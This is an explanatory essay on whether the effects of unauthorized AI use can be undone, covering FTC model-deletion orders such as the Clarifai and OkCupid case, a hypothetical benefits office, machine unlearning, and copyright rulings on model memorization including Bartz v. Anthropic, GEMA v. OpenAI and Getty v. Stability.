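# Can the Effects of Unauthorized AI Use Be Undone?

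## What a deletion order asks for, and how the effects of an AI use spread

Unauthorized AI use means building or using an AI system without the permission that law, contract, policy or consent requires. A company might train a face-recognition system on photographs that its customers uploaded for another purpose, or a civil servant might paste a citizen's file into a chatbot that her employer has banned. One legal response is a deletion mandate, which is a law, order or settlement term that requires someone to destroy data, outputs or whole models. When the mandate targets a model built with unlawfully obtained data, lawyers call the remedy model deletion or algorithmic disgorgement. The second term comes from disgorgement, an older remedy that makes wrongdoers hand over their gains.

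The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, began ordering model deletion in 2019. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) recounts that until then the usual remedies for misused data were fines, deletion of the data itself and enforceable promises of better conduct. The 2019 order concerned Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had collected Facebook users' data through deceptive claims, and it covered "any algorithms or equations, that originated, in whole or in part, from" that data. A 2021 settlement gave Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, ninety days to destroy what the FTC called "Affected Work Product", which according to the law firm Mintz (2024) meant any model or algorithm developed even partly with the users' data. The remedy has since been used outside the United States. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (Lee, 2025) reports that in January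 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator ordered the payment company Alipay to destroy a model that rated how likely people were to run short of funds. Alipay had built it on data about some 40 million people who had not properly consented.

The phrase "in whole or in part" is very broad. Wilf-Townsend calls it a "no bad bytes" rule because one unlawful record among billions is enough to require deleting the model, even if that record added nothing to the model's value or to anyone's harm. But the wording covers only data and things made from data, not effects such as a refused benefit claim or an unpaid month's rent.

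### How data becomes weights, and weights become outputs

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, is at bottom a very long list of numbers called weights. Training sets them. Software first cuts text into tokens, fragments usually shorter than a word: Hamburg's data protection authority, in an example that Lee repeats, splits the name Mia Müller into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The software then feeds in a run of tokens, and the model's arithmetic yields a probability for every token that could come next. The software compares those probabilities with the token that did come next, scores the error (the "loss"), and works out for each weight which direction would shrink it. Every weight then moves a tiny step:

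new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the loss with respect to that weight)

Then comes the next run of text. Meta's Llama 3.1, a model from 2024, went through more than 15 trillion tokens in this way.

Running a finished model uses the same arithmetic, but the weights don't change. The model uses its weights to turn the user's text into probabilities for the next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The user's text can change the weights only if somebody keeps it and later trains the model on it.

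Once training ends, the model no longer needs the data. It is a separate object, as Lee stresses, and its owner can give it to people who have never seen the training files and do not know what was in them. A single file's contribution also has no one location in the model. Each training step adjusts weights that all the earlier steps have already changed, so that contribution mixes with everything before and after it. LaLonde's *Explaining model disgorgement* compares this to trying to get the butter back out of a baked cake. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point by contrasting a model with a database, where an administrator can find a row and delete it. "Removing" data from a model usually means training a new one without it.

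A company that deletes its unlawful files after training keeps most of what it wanted from them. *No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training*, a position paper cited below as *Position* (2026), argues that such a company has "effectively laundered the benefit of the violation" into a permanent asset. This is the best argument for applying remedies to the model as well as the files.

### A thousand case files

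In a hypothetical case, a city benefits office has no permission to use outside AI tools, but a team there uploads 1,000 claimants' files to a commercial model and asks whether to continue or cut each claimant's payment. Staff act on 40 of the recommendations, all of them cuts. They email the full set of results to the housing department and the tax authority. The vendor keeps logs of the files and the model's answers, and trains its next model on them. An auditor discovers the unauthorized use six months later.

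Something close to the first step happened in the autumn of 2025, when staff of the Dutch city of Eindhoven put personal data about residents and colleagues into public AI sites, including documents under the Dutch Youth Act, internal reports and CVs. The law firm writer Westhoeve (2026), in *AI in the Workplace*, blames ignorance and convenience, not malice. According to Illingworth's *Is It Safe to Use ChatGPT for Work?*, the council found the leak by sampling its outgoing traffic and could not establish how much had leaked. The broadcaster NOS later put the figure at more than 1,000 documents in a single month.

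In the invented office the effects leave the original system by three routes: decisions, copies and further training.

Decisions are the least technical of these and probably the most neglected. Forty households now get less money, and deleting the model will not correct their records in the payment system or their bank balances. The other 960 households may also have been affected, because a caseworker who saw "continue" on the screen may have skipped a review that would have found an underpayment.

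*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 algorithms that people had campaigned against, 24 of which their owners had dropped. In most cases where an organisation dropped an algorithm after deployment, it never reviewed the decisions already made. As far as the researchers could tell, employers did not re-screen rejected résumés, and officials did not reopen closed child-welfare investigations. But UK exam boards withdrew the A-level grades that an algorithm had assigned in 2020 and used teachers' assessments instead, and a settlement in Idaho guaranteed people their original home-care budgets. The researchers chose cases partly for how much public documentation existed, so these are not rates for algorithms in general. Organisations presumably correct past decisions even less often when nobody has campaigned against the algorithm.

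*The Algorithmic Imprint* (2022) uses the same A-level episode to argue that removing an algorithm does not necessarily undo its consequences. Upol Ehsan, its lead author, told Georgia Tech that just because algorithms are software, "it doesn't mean there's an undo button there".

Effects also spread through copies. Each agency has a spreadsheet, which is soon copied into backups and perhaps merged as a column into the housing department's own records. The benefits office can ask for deletion but doesn't control any of these places. The FTC faced a similar problem with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used face recognition to identify suspected shoplifters. The FTC's order required Rite Aid to tell third parties that had received the images to delete them and any models derived from them. Lee points out that it is unclear what happens if the third parties refuse, since they never signed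 the settlement. Copies also lead to new decisions, since the housing department may turn someone down based on the emailed spreadsheet.

Further training spreads the effects to another model. The vendor's logs hold both the claimants' files and the first model's answers. Training another model on those answers is called distillation, and it produces a descendant model, meaning one made from another by copying, further training or distillation. An ordinary vendor could do this, since Lee describes using customers' data to improve AI services as established practice in the industry.

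How much 1,000 files matter to the new model depends on what the vendor is making. At 2,000 tokens each, they total 2 million tokens, or about one part in 7.5 million of a 15-trillion-token training set. But if the vendor trains an existing model a little further on these logs to sell as a benefits-assessment product, the files may account for most of what makes the product worth buying. Lee gives a similar real case, Thomson Reuters' legal assistant CoCounsel, which is built on OpenAI's GPT-4 with further training on some 30,000 legal questions. Those questions are a trivial share of the training text but probably provide most of the product's value to a lawyer.

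### Four questions inside the word "undo"

If the auditor tells the office to undo all this, she could be asking whether anyone can find the effects, whether anyone can remove them, whether an outsider can check the removal, or whether the claimants can get back to where they would have been without the AI use. These questions can have different answers.

**Finding the effects** depends on records. If staff noted which cuts came from the model, someone can list the 40 households in an afternoon. Otherwise, those cuts look like any others. Quick deletion is therefore risky. An office that wipes its chat history on the day of discovery protects the claimants' privacy but may destroy the only list of whom it harmed. Hartholt (2026), in *Ook ChatGPT-gesprekken van ambtenaren kunnen openbaar worden via Woo*, also warns Dutch officials that their AI chats may become public under the open-government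 act and that deleting them can have legal consequences.

**Removal** is easy for a file on the office's own server, depends on the recipients' goodwill for the emailed spreadsheets, and is hard for the vendor's weights. *AI Model Disgorgement* (2023) defines the goal as eliminating both the improperly used data and its effects on any component of the model. LaLonde distinguishes this from destroying the model, but concedes that where nobody can extract the effects, an order to extract them amounts to an order to destroy the model. Machine unlearning aims for a middle way by trying to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data.

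Bogen and colleagues call a filter that stops the model from printing a claimant's name suppression, and it leaves the weights unchanged. They also warn that a developer could retrain a model without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman and still get one that draws something very like him, because models generalise from the rest of their training data. Similarly, a vendor could retrain without one claimant's file and the new model might still recommend cutting her payment, because it learned the pattern from the other 999 files.

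Checking a deletion is a problem even when everyone is honest, because an outsider who receives a deletion notice learns little beyond what the sender says. As Illingworth relays, Eindhoven's council had asked OpenAI to delete the files, but by June 2026 OpenAI had not even confirmed doing so.

**Putting people back** requires a standard, the counterfactual baseline, which is the state of affairs that would exist if the unauthorized use had never happened. This is easy to confuse with the state of affairs before the use.

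One of the 40 claimants was receiving $900 a month. The model recommended $600, and the office paid her that from March to August. Suppose that without the model, her caseworker would have held the usual April review, seen that she had started part-time work, and set the payment at $800. At this baseline, she would have received $900 once and $800 five times, or $4,900. She received $3,600, so the office owes her $1,300. From September it should pay her $800 a month, rather than the current $600 or the original $900. It also owes her for any late fee on her rent that she would have avoided with the $800 payment.

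Erasing her file from the model prevents some later harm, such as a leak or another round of training, but her payment stays at $600 and the $1,300 is still missing. If the erased log held the note about her part-time work, the $800 is now harder to establish.

Nobody observes the baseline, so someone has to choose one and then estimate it. The alternative to the unapproved model could be a caseworker deciding by hand, or an approved model that might have made the same cut. Lee treats this choice as a normative question and uses it to criticize model deletion, which assumes that there would have been no model without the unlawful data. That is often implausible. If including Shakespeare in GPT-4's training data had been illegal, the fair comparison would be GPT-4 trained without Shakespeare, which would be equivalent for nearly every purpose. By this reasoning, the vendor should probably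 be allowed to keep its large general model despite the 1,000 files, but not its specialised benefits product. Courts face a related choice over taint, the legal link between an unlawful step and what someone later obtained because of it.

Estimating 40 baselines is slow, and institutions find ways to avoid it. Johnson and colleagues report that the Dutch government paid €30,000 to every family that an algorithm had falsely accused of benefits fraud. A flat sum requires no such estimates, but it overpays some families and underpays others. In Arkansas, where an algorithm had cut disabled people's home care, a settlement gave $460,000 to three plaintiffs, while hundreds of others in much the same position got nothing.

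### Unlawful data and unlawful use

The benefits office and its vendor did different things wrong, if the vendor did anything wrong. If the vendor built its original model lawfully, the office still should not have used it, but that use did not change the model's weights. Deleting the model would then do nothing for the 40 households and would take a lawful tool away from every other customer. The households need a review of their payments. The vendor's next model is different because the vendor used the claimants' files to make it, so deleting it would remove something the files helped to produce.

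Lee calls the two remedies data-based and use-based disgorgement, and thinks regulators have begun to blur them. Her main example is Rite Aid. The FTC objected to how the company used face recognition. It said Rite Aid had put the cameras disproportionately in areas where most residents were not White, and that an employee had stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. But the deletion clause covered images and any models derived from them. Outside firms had developed the technology and Rite Aid was not in the business of building models, so on Lee's reading the clause did the company no harm. The same order also banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for five years, which seems to address the misuse much more directly.

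Deleting an AI tool can be a suitable response to a harmful use when the tool has only one purpose and nobody can repair it. Amazon built a program to screen job applicants and found that it marked down résumés containing the word "women's". Engineers removed that fault but could not rule out others, and the company scrapped the program. This protected future applicants but would not have helped anyone the program had already turned away.

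The vendor's position is more awkward than either of these. It may not have known that the office lacked permission to upload the files. An order to delete the new model would then harm the vendor and everyone who had built on that model, while the office, which broke the rule, would lose nothing.

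## Clarifai and the US orders to delete models

Clarifai, an American company that sells image-recognition software, trained models on personal data that another organisation had given it without permission. Its position was nearly the same as that of the vendor in the invented benefits office example, except that Clarifai had asked for the data.

In September 2014 Clarifai's founder, Matthew Zeiler, wrote to a founder of the dating site OkCupid that his company was collecting data and that "OKCupid must have a HUGE amount of awesome data for this", according to court documents quoted in Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny*. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* alleges that OkCupid then gave Clarifai access to nearly three million user photos, along with each user's demographic and location information. The companies signed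 no contract, and OkCupid set no limits on how Clarifai could use the files. Clarifai paid nothing, but OkCupid's founders had personally invested in Clarifai. OkCupid's privacy policy allowed it to share data with service providers, business partners and sister companies, or with others once users had had a chance to opt out. Clarifai did not fit any of those three categories, and OkCupid never told its users about the sharing.

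They could have found out in July 2019 from The New York Times' *Facial Recognition Tech Is Growing Stronger, Thanks to Your Face*. Zeiler told the paper that Clarifai had built a face database from OkCupid pictures and used it to make a service that identified the age, sex and race of faces. He also said he would sell face recognition to foreign governments, armies and police forces in the right circumstances. The FTC opened an investigation after the article appeared. The complaint alleges that OkCupid told worried users it had not released their information to Clarifai. In May 2022, the FTC petitioned to make OkCupid's owner, Match, hand over documents, according to Biometric Update's *FTC order bars OkCupid from misleading users about biometric data sharing*.

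The case ended with a settlement on 30 March 2026. Under the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), OkCupid and Match neither admit nor deny the allegations, and they must not misrepresent how they handle personal data. They pay nothing, because the FTC has no power to impose penalties for the violations it alleged, and the order doesn't require anyone to delete anything. The charge was deception over a promise in OkCupid's privacy policy. The order doesn't name Clarifai as a defendant, and the FTC did not accuse it of wrongdoing.

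Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April 2026 that it had deleted the photos anyway. On 16 April it told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, that it had not shared the data with anyone else and had also deleted "any models trained on the data". Trahan welcomed this but thought the FTC should never have accepted less. An FTC spokesman dismissed the issue as baseless. Reuters asked Clarifai how many models it had deleted and how long they had been in use, but got no reply.

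### What eleven years of use could leave behind

Clarifai had access to the photos for up to eleven years and seven months. Even if both of its statements are true, and the photos and every model trained on them are gone, much is still unaccounted for.

Most obviously, deleting the model does not undo whatever customers did with its results. If a shop ran its camera footage through the age-and-sex service in 2018 and saved the results, they remain in the shop's database after the model is deleted. Clarifai's assurance that it had not shared the data covers the photos and profiles it received, not the outputs it sold. Nothing public identifies the customers of that service. Clarifai has worked for the US military, but no public document connects that work with OkCupid.

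Later models are harder to account for. A company that wants a better face model usually builds on its old one. It may continue training from the old weights, or use the old model to label new pictures and train the next model on those labels. A 2020 model made the second way would descend from the OkCupid model without having processed any OkCupid photos. Read literally, "any models trained on the data" doesn't include it. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) lists derived models and licences to other firms as ways the deleted models might survive, and says it is unknown whether they do.

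Only Clarifai's own records could settle this, and the deletion may have made them less useful. An investigator who suspects that a newer model learned from an older one would want to compare the two, but can't once the older one is deleted. It makes more sense to list a model's customers and the models derived from it before deleting it. The FTC had included a similar requirement in an order seven years earlier.

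### The wording of the earlier orders

Before 2019 the FTC generally let companies keep what they had built. According to Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data*, Google and YouTube kept the algorithms trained on children's data even when the FTC penalised them over that data. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, later called the Everalbum order "an important course correction" from that settlement.

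The Cambridge Analytica order came first, in November 2019. The political consultancy had obtained its data through a Facebook app that falsely told users it would not collect identifying information. Byte Back's *FTC Issues Opinion and Order Against Cambridge Analytica for Deceiving Facebook* (2019) reports that 250,000 to 270,000 people used the app and that the company also got data on 50 to 65 million of their Facebook friends, or some 200 friends for each user.

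The FTC's *Final Order* required the company to destroy this data, as well as algorithms and "any information or work product" made from it "in whole or in part." The word "information" would cover a spreadsheet of voter scores as well as the model that produced them. The company also had to give the FTC a sworn list, with addresses and phone numbers, of everyone with whom it had shared the data or anything derived from it. Both were due within ten days after the order's effective date, which was sixty days after service.

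The Cambridge Analytica order is the most thorough on paper, but it had the least to apply to. The company had already filed for bankruptcy when the FTC announced the case in July 2019, and it didn't oppose the FTC's motion. Its former chief executive, Alexander Nix, and the app's developer, Aleksandr Kogan, accepted separate settlements that also required them to destroy algorithms derived from the data, according to the FTC opinion. So no solvent company that wanted to keep its models has contested the broadest wording in these orders.

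Everalbum, one such company, told users of its photo app, Ever, that it would apply face recognition only if they switched the feature on. The FTC (2021) alleged that the feature was on by default, with no way to turn it off, for everyone outside three US states and the European Union. The company also kept the photos of people who closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them.

The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* required Everalbum to destroy three kinds of material. Within thirty days, it had to destroy the photos and videos of people who had asked to deactivate their accounts. Within ninety days, it had to destroy the "face embeddings" of users who had not consented to them. A face embedding is a list of numbers that software computes from a picture of a face so it can compare that face with others. Everalbum also had ninety days to destroy the "Affected Work Product",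 meaning models developed even partly "using Biometric Information" from Ever's users. Users could prevent the destruction of their embeddings by consenting to them before the deadline, but the order made no such exception for the models.

This 2021 wording is narrower than the 2019 wording for Cambridge Analytica. It covers photos, embeddings and models, but has no general clause for results that a model has already produced, and it doesn't require the company to list who received anything. If the FTC had applied the 2019 wording to Clarifai, the company would have had to destroy any old age and race labels it still held, and probably a later model trained on those labels, since both would have originated partly from the photos. Under the 2021 wording, a label is not a model, and a lawyer could argue that the later model was not developed "using" the photos. I expect that argument to matter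 more as companies train more of their models on the outputs of other models.

The next order, in March 2022, concerned Kurbo, a children's weight-management app owned by WW, formerly Weight Watchers. The companies had collected children's data without proper parental permission. The children's privacy law, unlike the general ban on deception, allows penalties, and the companies paid $1.5 million, according to the Justice Department. They also had ninety days to destroy any models built even partly with the children's data. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) concluded that the FTC might now demand this even if the original violation had nothing to do with the models. Margot Kaminski, a law professor who reviewed the literature for Jotwell in 2025, also lists orders against the doorbell camera maker Ring and the classroom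 platform Edmodo in 2023, and the software company Avast in 2024.

### Who certifies, and who looks

Everalbum itself had to certify the deletion of each of the three layers in a written statement to the FTC, sworn under penalty of perjury. If another law required it to keep a file, such as evidence in a lawsuit, it had to describe the file, name the law, and swear to the deletion later. It had to create records for ten years and keep each one for five, including accounts, staff records, complaints and "all records necessary to demonstrate full compliance". FTC staff could demand further sworn reports and documents with ten days' notice, interview willing employees, and pose as customers.

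Cambridge Analytica had to go further and give the FTC access, including passwords, to any of its computers that held information about its role and assets. Both orders allow the FTC to inspect, but neither requires an inspection, an independent auditor or a technical test of any model.

The best public evidence of what happens after a deletion order is the compliance report that Paravision, formerly Everalbum, filed a year after its order and its chief executive swore to on 5 May 2022. In the report's only sentence on deletion, the company says it sent the FTC its statements on time "confirming it deleted the data required". The report doesn't list the models, explain how engineers found them or the backups, or indicate that anyone outside the company checked. It therefore tells outsiders almost nothing about the models, although an exhibit includes about three dozen signed forms in which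 staff acknowledge receiving a copy of the order.

This doesn't mean that Paravision lied. A chief executive who swears falsely risks prosecution, and the company risks civil penalties for each violation of the order, so a sworn certificate is more credible than a press release. But an executive can swear in good faith that every affected model is gone and still be wrong, because an engineer has a copy on an old drive or nobody remembers which model supplied the starting weights for the current one. An inspector would also face the technical limits on testing what a model has learned, but could read the training logs and ask to see the backups.

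Clarifai's assurances are weaker than Paravision's. No order requires Clarifai to keep records of the deletion or to answer follow-up questions within ten days. Clarifai made its statement about the models, the harder one to check, to a congressional office. OkCupid and Match must send the FTC sworn reports and keep records under a twenty-year order, but those duties concern what they tell their users from now on.

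### The wrongdoer's gain

Model deletion is meant to take away what the wrongdoer gained and to protect the people in the data. How much of that gain it removes depends heavily on timing.

Suppose a company avoids $2 million in licence fees by using photos without permission to train a model, which earns $1 million a year for six years before a better one replaces it. The company makes $6 million, compared with $4 million if it had paid for the photos. If a regulator orders deletion after two years, the company has to buy the photos after all and perhaps loses half a year's sales while it retrains. It ends up with $3.5 million, less than if it had obeyed the law. If the order comes in year eleven, the company has already stopped using the model, so deleting it costs nothing and the company keeps the full $6 million.

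Clarifai is probably much closer to year eleven than to year two. It began working with the photos in 2014 and had a working service by 2019. A face model of that age would have had little commercial value left in 2026, though Clarifai could show otherwise by answering the question about how long the models were in use. The deletion also takes nothing from OkCupid, which the FTC said had broken its promise, or from the founders who had invested in Clarifai, unless it lowers the value of shares they still hold.

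Everalbum lost its models much sooner, but the effect on its business is still hard to see. Paravision told the FTC in 2022 that the technology it was selling was among the highest ranked in the world and had not been trained on anything from the Ever app. The company may have paid heavily to replace the data, or the Ever photos may never have been essential. Its engineers also presumably kept what they had learned from building the first models, which no order could remove. Paravision's report to the FTC doesn't give the cost of replacing the data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gain the FTC removed.

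### The people in the photos

For the people in the data, deleting their entries from any collection of named faces usually matters more than deleting the model. A face-recognition model learns from its training photos to turn any face into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for two pictures of the same person. To identify a stranger, the operator needs a separate collection of named faces to compare her with. A woman whose dating photo helped train the model is identifiable if her picture or embedding is in that collection. Otherwise, she is in roughly the same position as anyone else who walks past the camera.

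So deleting her photo protects her from leaks and further training, and deleting her embedding protects her from matching. Deleting the model mainly protects other people on whom customers would have used it. The Everalbum order covered embeddings in a separate clause. Clarifai's statements, as Reuters reported them, mention data and models, but it is unclear whether "data" included any embeddings the company had computed.

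Some of the damage lies outside all three. OkCupid's users lost the chance to refuse, and many probably still don't know it. The Next Web, citing lawyers at Venable, notes that the 2026 settlement does not require the companies to notify anyone. The users also get no money. Their loss would be hard to price, but a notice would have cost little, and without one a user can't ask whether her photos were among the three million.

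### The argument over the remedy

The main argument for model deletion is that such losses are hard to price. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, called it "an innovative and promising remedy". According to Kaminski, its supporters like it because privacy law is bad at identifying and measuring harm. A regulator who orders a model destroyed doesn't have to show how much each user lost. The threat of deletion may also deter companies that would treat a fine as a business expense, though nobody seems to have measured this.

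There is also a more specific reason. In 2021 the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management* that the FTC could not use section 13(b) of its founding statute to make companies hand over past profits, a remedy called disgorgement. Wilf-Townsend argues that model deletion survives that ruling because it controls a company's future conduct and involves no payment, so it isn't really disgorgement. Kaminski suspects that the commissioners were developing model deletion to replace the power they had lost. If so, the OkCupid case was a nearly ideal occasion to use it, because the FTC sued under section 13(b), had no power to fine, and knew of a company that had trained models on the photos.

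Wilf-Townsend's objection that one bad record can force the deletion of a huge model has little force against Clarifai. He would have courts ask how much of a model's value comes from the unlawful data, then weigh the defendant's culpability, the hardship on each side and milder alternatives such as filtering. Clarifai used the OkCupid photos to build a specific service, so they probably accounted for a large share of its value. A court would still have to estimate that share, since Zeiler told The New York Times that Clarifai also had training images from a large social media company. Kaminski replies that a valuation test brings back the problem that made deletion attractive, and she has a point. The test seems worth the trouble for a general-purpose language model, but much less so for a narrow product built on one dubious dataset.

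By March 2025, Lee had counted at least nine FTC settlements with deletion terms after Cambridge Analytica. Her broader criticism is that the remedy has spread well beyond its original purpose, which was to stop anyone profiting from their own wrong. That purpose fits models built on unlawful data, but not the misuse of a lawfully built model. For misuse, Lee looks to product recalls, which depend on whether the product is hazardous and hardly at all on the maker's guilt. Recalls can also range from a warning label or repairs to a halt in production and refunds. She also warns that deletion can miss the wrongdoer and hurt innocent firms, as the benefits-office case illustrated.

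The Clarifai case supports about half of this. The deletion did not affect OkCupid. But Clarifai had asked for the photos and received them free, so taking away its models seems fair even if the FTC had no deception charge to bring against it. Lee's comparison with recalls is more useful for thinking about Clarifai's customers. A manufacturer that recalls a faulty heater has to tell the people who bought it. If Clarifai had written to everyone who used the age-and-race service, those customers could have checked what they still held and what they had done with it.

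It is too early to say whether the FTC has dropped the remedy. According to The Next Web, the OkCupid settlement was the agency's first privacy case under the general ban on unfair and deceptive practices since Andrew Ferguson became chair. The defendants also did not hold the models, but that only partly explains the remedy's absence, because the clause about outside recipients in Rite Aid's 2024 order would have fitted OkCupid with few changes. The clause would not have bound Clarifai, but it would have put a request to delete the photos and models in a public order. The FTC could also have demanded a sworn list of recipients, as it did from Cambridge Analytica in 2019.

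## Copyright and privacy rulings on whether a model contains its training data

The FTC orders required companies to delete models because of the data used to train them. Copyright law and European privacy law depend more on what the model retains after training. A court could treat a model whose weights contain a novel as a copy of that novel and order the model destroyed. If the weights contain only general patterns of language, an order to destroy all copies would cover only the training files.

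The largest copyright recovery so far, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, was for pirated files rather than for training a model on books. Authors sued Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, for downloading books from two pirate collections, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC*, Judge William Alsup held in June 2025 that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, the American exception that permits some copying without the owner's consent, but that downloading and keeping pirated books was not. The case settled that August, so no appeal court reviewed his reasoning.

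### What Anthropic paid for and what it kept

The parties' *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) requires Anthropic to pay $1.5 billion in four instalments. Within thirty days of the final judgment, Anthropic must also destroy every file it downloaded from the two collections and "any copies that originate from the torrented copies", but it keeps its scans of the same books. It must then certify the destruction in writing to the authors' lawyers. The clause doesn't provide for an inspection.

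Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who succeeded Alsup, approved the settlement on 20 July 2026 (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). The settlement covers 482,460 books at about $3,000 each, and owners had claimed 91.3% of them by April. One objector also wanted Anthropic's models deleted. The judge answered that this went beyond the settlement, and cited Anthropic's statement that no part of either collection had been in the training data of any of its commercially released language models.

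If that statement is right, even the FTC's 2019 wording would probably not have applied to the Claude models on sale. But the statement doesn't cover models that Anthropic may have trained for research and never released. The authors gave up their past claims over the "training, research, development, and production of AI models", which includes those unreleased models. They kept their claims over what the models output and over anything Anthropic did after 25 August 2025, and they gave Anthropic no licence for future training.

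Nobody seems to have read the destruction clause as covering models, though its word "copies" could have allowed that reading. If a research model had memorized a pirated novel and the law treated its weights as a copy of that novel, the model would be a copy that originated from a torrented file, and Anthropic would have to destroy it. But the clause's heading is "Dataset Destruction Obligations", and the judge described its benefit to the authors as the destruction of their pirated works.

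If the thirty days began with the July judgment, Anthropic had to destroy the files by 19 August 2026. There is no public confirmation that it did, and the agreement exempts anything the company has a legal duty to preserve. That exemption may cover many of the files. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) mentions a group of lawsuits by 100 authors and publishers who opted out of the settlement, and their lawyers presumably want the pirated files as evidence.

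PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2026) reports that in a joint court filing of 23 October, both sides expected the first settlement payments to go out in the week of 23 November. The official Anthropic Copyright Settlement website put that first instalment at about 70% of each award. Writer Beware reports that three notices of appeal had been filed by then. Two came from law firms seeking a share of the legal fees, and the third came from an author who objected to the size of the payouts and the exclusion of books without a registered copyright.

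These payments don't restore the authors to where they would otherwise have been. Under Alsup's ruling, Anthropic could lawfully have bought one copy of each book and trained on that, which would have earned the author perhaps a few dollars. $3,000 is far above that baseline, even after an equal split with a publisher, which is the default while a publishing contract is in force. The judge instead compared the $3,000 with $750, the usual statutory minimum. If the law had required Anthropic to negotiate a training licence, the baseline would have been the price of that licence, which nobody knows. Anthropic downloaded millions of books, but the settlement pays only for the 482,460 on its list. The owners of the others can still sue.

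### Nine song lyrics in Munich

A German court has gone further and held that a model can itself be an unlawful copy. GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, including "Atemlos" and "Über den Wolken". According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, GEMA argued that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorized the lyrics in their weights, and that simple questions to the chatbot were enough to make it reproduce them almost word for word.

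On 11 November 2025, the Regional Court of Munich I largely agreed. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* reports that the court was convinced the lyrics were "reproducibly contained" in the models. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) explains that the court found reproduction in the copyright sense both in the model and in its answers to users. OpenAI would therefore infringe by holding the weights even if an output filter stopped the chatbot from ever printing a line of "Atemlos".

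OpenAI's main obstacle was the scope of the text and data mining exception, which lets people copy works to analyse them. The court accepted that the exception covers copying works to prepare a training set, but did not extend it to training the model. Norton Rose Fulbright's *A landmark decision in Munich* explains that permanently memorizing a lyric in a model goes beyond analysing it.

The court's remedy is narrower than its reasoning. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports that the court upheld GEMA's claims for an injunction, information and damages, but dismissed a claim that the chatbot had wrongly attributed altered lyrics to the songwriters. The injunction forbids OpenAI to reproduce the lyrics or to store them on infrastructure in Germany. It doesn't require OpenAI to destroy either model, and the storage ban seems not to cover servers in other countries. Hogan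 Lovells lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

### Getty's photographs in London

A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London ruled for Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty Images, a photo agency, said Stability had trained the generator on its pictures. Stability trained the generator outside the UK, so the judge, Joanna Smith, saw no basis for a claim about the training itself in a British court.

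That left Getty with a claim about imports. British law restricts dealing in an "infringing copy" from abroad, a term that includes an imported article whose making in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty said the weights of Stable Diffusion fitted this definition, but did not say that they contained its photographs. According to Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal*, Getty's position was that the definition doesn't require a copy.

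Getty was in effect asking for a rule based on a model's origin, much like the FTC's. Smith refused, holding that an infringing copy has to be a copy and that this model had never stored one. SiliconANGLE (2025) quotes her as accepting that exposure to the photographs had altered the weights, but finding that the finished model "does not store any of those Copyright Works".

The Munich and London rulings conflict less than they appear to. GEMA offered evidence that the models could reproduce its songs, and the court accepted it. Getty never alleged that Stable Diffusion stored its pictures, so Smith had no reason to find that it did. If a novelist could prove in London that a language model reproduces her whole book, much of Smith's reasoning would support her. The real disagreement is over whether a model that stores nothing can still be unlawful because of how someone made it, which the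 Munich court did not have to decide.

Smith thought a higher court should consider the point. IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim* reports that she gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025, and CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI* gives 3 February 2026 as the filing deadline. If Getty wins, weights trained abroad on unlicensed pictures could count as infringing copies in the UK, regardless of what the weights contain.

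Even then, the effect on Stability might be small. Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that the company brings the weights into the UK only when someone there downloads them. Customers of the web version use weights on foreign servers, which would presumably remain lawful. As with the German injunction, a company could keep its model by hosting it in another country.

### Measuring what a model has memorized

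If liability depends on whether a model stores a particular work, someone has to test the model for that work. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) reports tests for 200 books in 14 models whose weights anyone can download. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that Meta used to train its Llama models.

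The test starts with a passage of 100 tokens from a book. The researchers give the model the first 50 and calculate how likely it is to continue with exactly the next 50. This is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens:

probability of the passage = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Here p₁ is the probability the model assigns to the first correct token, p₂ is the probability of the second given everything before it, and so on. The product shrinks quickly. A model that gives every correct token a 90% chance completes the passage only about once in 200 tries, since 0.9⁵⁰ is about 0.5%.

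Cooper and colleagues count a passage as memorized if the product is at least 0.1%, or one try in a thousand. They repeat the test every ten characters to the end of the book, which gives about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. A book's coverage is the share of its text that falls inside at least one memorized continuation.

To check whether lucky guesses could meet the one-in-a-thousand threshold, the researchers also tested books published in 2025, after Meta had trained the models. In one novel, every passage except the copyright notice and popular quotations scored less than a trillionth of the threshold, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the hits.

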